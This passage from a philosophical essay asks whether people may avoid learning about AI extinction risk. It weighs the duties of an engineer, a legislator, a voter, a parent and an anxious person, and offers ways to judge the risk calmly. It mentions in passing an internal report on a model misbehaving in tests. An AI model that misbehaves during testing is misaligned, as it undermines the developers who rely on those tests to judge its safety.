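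The right makes most sense when the information mainly concerns the person who refuses it. If the woman wants children, it also concerns them, because each child could inherit the mutation. Some clinics can test her embryos and transfer only those without the mutation, but not tell her whether any had it, so she protects her child without learning her own result. Similarly, people may be able to meet some of their obligations to others over AI without knowing much about it. Someone who can't face the subject could donate wherever a trusted friend chooses.

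### Reasons to blame them

The usual example of wilful ignorance is a drug courier who doesn't look in the secret compartment of his car, so he can later say he didn't know. Grušovnik's *Knowledge Avoidance* quotes a definition by the philosopher of law Douglas Husak, under which the courier is wilfully blind if he suspects the truth, fails to use quick, reliable and ordinary means of checking it, and wants to stay ignorant to escape blame. On the standard legal account, he is then as guilty as someone who knew.

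Marek doesn't fit the definition, because he wants to sleep, not to escape blame. But wanting to avoid pain doesn't always excuse ignorance. Grušovnik also quotes a Vietnam veteran who stopped thinking about why he was there because the questions were too ugly. He compared them to a dark room full of animal noises, and said he quietly shut the door. His reason was much like Marek's, but he was a soldier in a war that was killing people. Someone whose ignorance lets him go on harming others has to face the questions he is avoiding, even if they are painful.

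Another objection is that nobody deals with a shared problem if everyone leaves the reading to someone else. Not everyone needs to read about AI, but it is unfair to rely on other people's reading while claiming an exemption you would deny them. One way to test an excuse is to imagine that everyone could use it. Plenty of readers would remain if people with a history of severe anxiety abstained. But if everyone who expected to find the subject unpleasant did the same, the remaining readers would mostly be people who enjoy it, and they may not be the best judges of how large the risk is.

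### Five people

An engineer at an AI company is the closest to the shipowner, because her salary depends on work that may add to the danger. If she leaves an internal report on how a model misbehaved in tests unopened so that she can say she didn't know, she fits Husak's definition, because she suspects a problem and could check in an hour. If she skips a book about extinction, she doesn't clearly fit it, because reading the book isn't a quick and reliable way to find out, and people who have read many such books still disagree. But she shouldn't build the systems for years without ever looking into the risk.

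Grušovnik describes two tests of guilt discussed by the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch, and they give different results for this engineer. Under the first, she is as guilty as someone who knew, but only if she would have done the same with full knowledge. If she would have resigned on reading the report, she is less guilty under this test, even if that is why she didn't read it. Under the second, which Sarch prefers, her guilt depends on whether she broke a duty to inform herself without a good justification. The second test gives the more sensible answer, because if the subject makes her ill, she has a reason to change jobs, but not to keep doing this one without informing herself.

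A legislator sought his power, and he can't avoid affecting the outcome, because abstaining on a bill also changes its chances. His staff can read and summarise the reports, so he can meet his duty with less distress than most people. He owes the public the same care whether he is voting to ban a technology or to leave it alone.

An ordinary voter owes much less. An evening spent reading a summary that covers the main objections is probably enough, unless an election depends on the issue.

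The parent's case is less obvious. A mother who finds a lump on her child has to take him to a doctor, however frightened she is, because the doctor may be able to treat it. Marek can't do anything comparable about extinction. He could spend more time with his children, but he might want to do that anyway, and they are better off if he isn't losing sleep. So his duty to inquire comes mostly from being a voter, although he feels responsible mainly as a father. He may skip the book if he reads the summary.

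Someone with severe anxiety and no influence can legitimately avoid even the summary. She should still follow Clifford's minimum and not assure other people that there is nothing to worry about. Her friends have a duty too, and Dorota would be wrong to press the book on her.

### Motives for dismissing the risk and for accepting it

Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, discussed the psychology of AI risk with the therapist Ivanov. They described many people as openly admitting to looking away. These people hear Meindertsma out and then tell him they don't want to go into it too much because it sounds bad to think about. Ivanov's mother told him she wanted to believe he was wrong. James knew of a less sympathetic case. A leading biologist had told him even if telepathy were real, scientists should band together to keep it hidden, because it would upset so much of their work.

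People also have motives for believing the risk is high. Ivanov says AI safety is a lot of fun and he wouldn't swap it for any other job. He also thinks being an anxious person makes him more inclined to care about dangers. Many people in the field might lose friends, status and a salary if the risk turned out to be tiny.

Clifford told a second, less famous story about people who were too ready to believe in a danger. On an island, a group of citizens accused the members of a religion of stealing children from their families. The accusers published charges against individual members and did all they could to damage those members' careers. A commission found the accused innocent, and the accusers could easily have discovered this themselves. Clifford judged them as harshly as he judged the shipowner, and would have done so even if later evidence had proved them right.

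Meindertsma and Ivanov both fear a catastrophe, and they admit that it is easier to see the other side's problems. Meindertsma, for instance, thinks that believing AI ought to replace humanity is a way of coping with the risk. A sceptic could just as easily call campaigning a way of coping, and such motives don't determine which belief is true.

A reader can estimate how far to trust her own judgment of an argument. Suppose she thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound argument would convince her 90% of the time, and an unsound one 60% of the time, because she would love to work in the field. If the argument convinces her, the chance that it is sound rises only from 50% to 60%. If she could train herself to accept only 20% of unsound arguments, the chance would rise to 82%. A frightened reader is too ready to dismiss arguments. If he would dismiss 95% of unsound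 arguments but also 70% of sound ones, dismissing this one should make him only 58% confident that it is unsound.

James thought the best investigator is eager for one side to be right and equally nervous about being deceived, while someone with no interest in the result makes a hopeless one. A frightened reader could try to state the argument so well that a believer would accept his summary, and only then name the step he rejects. "It can't be that bad" wouldn't count, because it rejects the conclusion without identifying a faulty step. Someone who enjoys the belief could write down everything she would lose if the risk turned out to be 1%, then ask a person with none of those things at stake to read the same argument. She could also decide now what events over the next year would lower her estimate.

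### Learning the size of the risk without dwelling on it

Hutchinson tries to take a middle position. She wants to keep learning about how the future might go and how likely each possibility is, without dwelling on how it feels. If staring at the sun would blind you, she writes, "use instruments to learn its brightness". She finds it useful when friends remind her that her duty is to help improve the world, not to feel its sadness. Such a reminder can relieve people who think it would be callous to feel anything less than horror.

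Meindertsma's experience suggests that people can examine the risk without dwelling on it, at least for a while. He thought about AI safety for years without feeling scared. After he saw GPT-4, he pictured in detail how things could go wrong in his own life, and for about two months he cried every few days. GPT-4 may also have raised his estimate, but he attributes his distress to imagining the danger in his own life.

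Hutchinson finds the separation harder. She thinks people need a concrete picture of the dangers to work out how to avoid them. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, provided one, and she is grateful for it, though it left her in tears. Her efforts to understand the probabilities sometimes turn into a feeling that she ought to confront the future. One of her friends cries when he has to think through what the future might look like.

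How well the separation works probably depends on what a person needs to know. An engineer who designs safeguards has to imagine failures in detail. Marek has a simpler question, whether to do anything differently, and he can answer it from arguments and numbers. He might even judge better without the scenes, because adding detail to a story often makes it more convincing even though it makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told.

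Staying calm also has a drawback, since people who never feel a danger may never do anything about it. Meindertsma regrets that he didn't work on safety during his calm years. Ivanov, who lived in Russia, understood a couple of days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine that war was possible, but he didn't feel it until the war began. But Meindertsma also says that he now has to ignore the risk every so often just to function.

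He also suspects that AI safety attracts people who can think about frightening things without feeling bad, so a newcomer may find it harder than they do. If Valentine is right that some believers use hard thinking to escape emotional pain, a person can go on calmly studying the risk long after she has learned what she needed to know.

Marek doesn't need to study it for long. He could ask Dorota which chapters make the argument, and he could skip the ones that describe how everyone dies.
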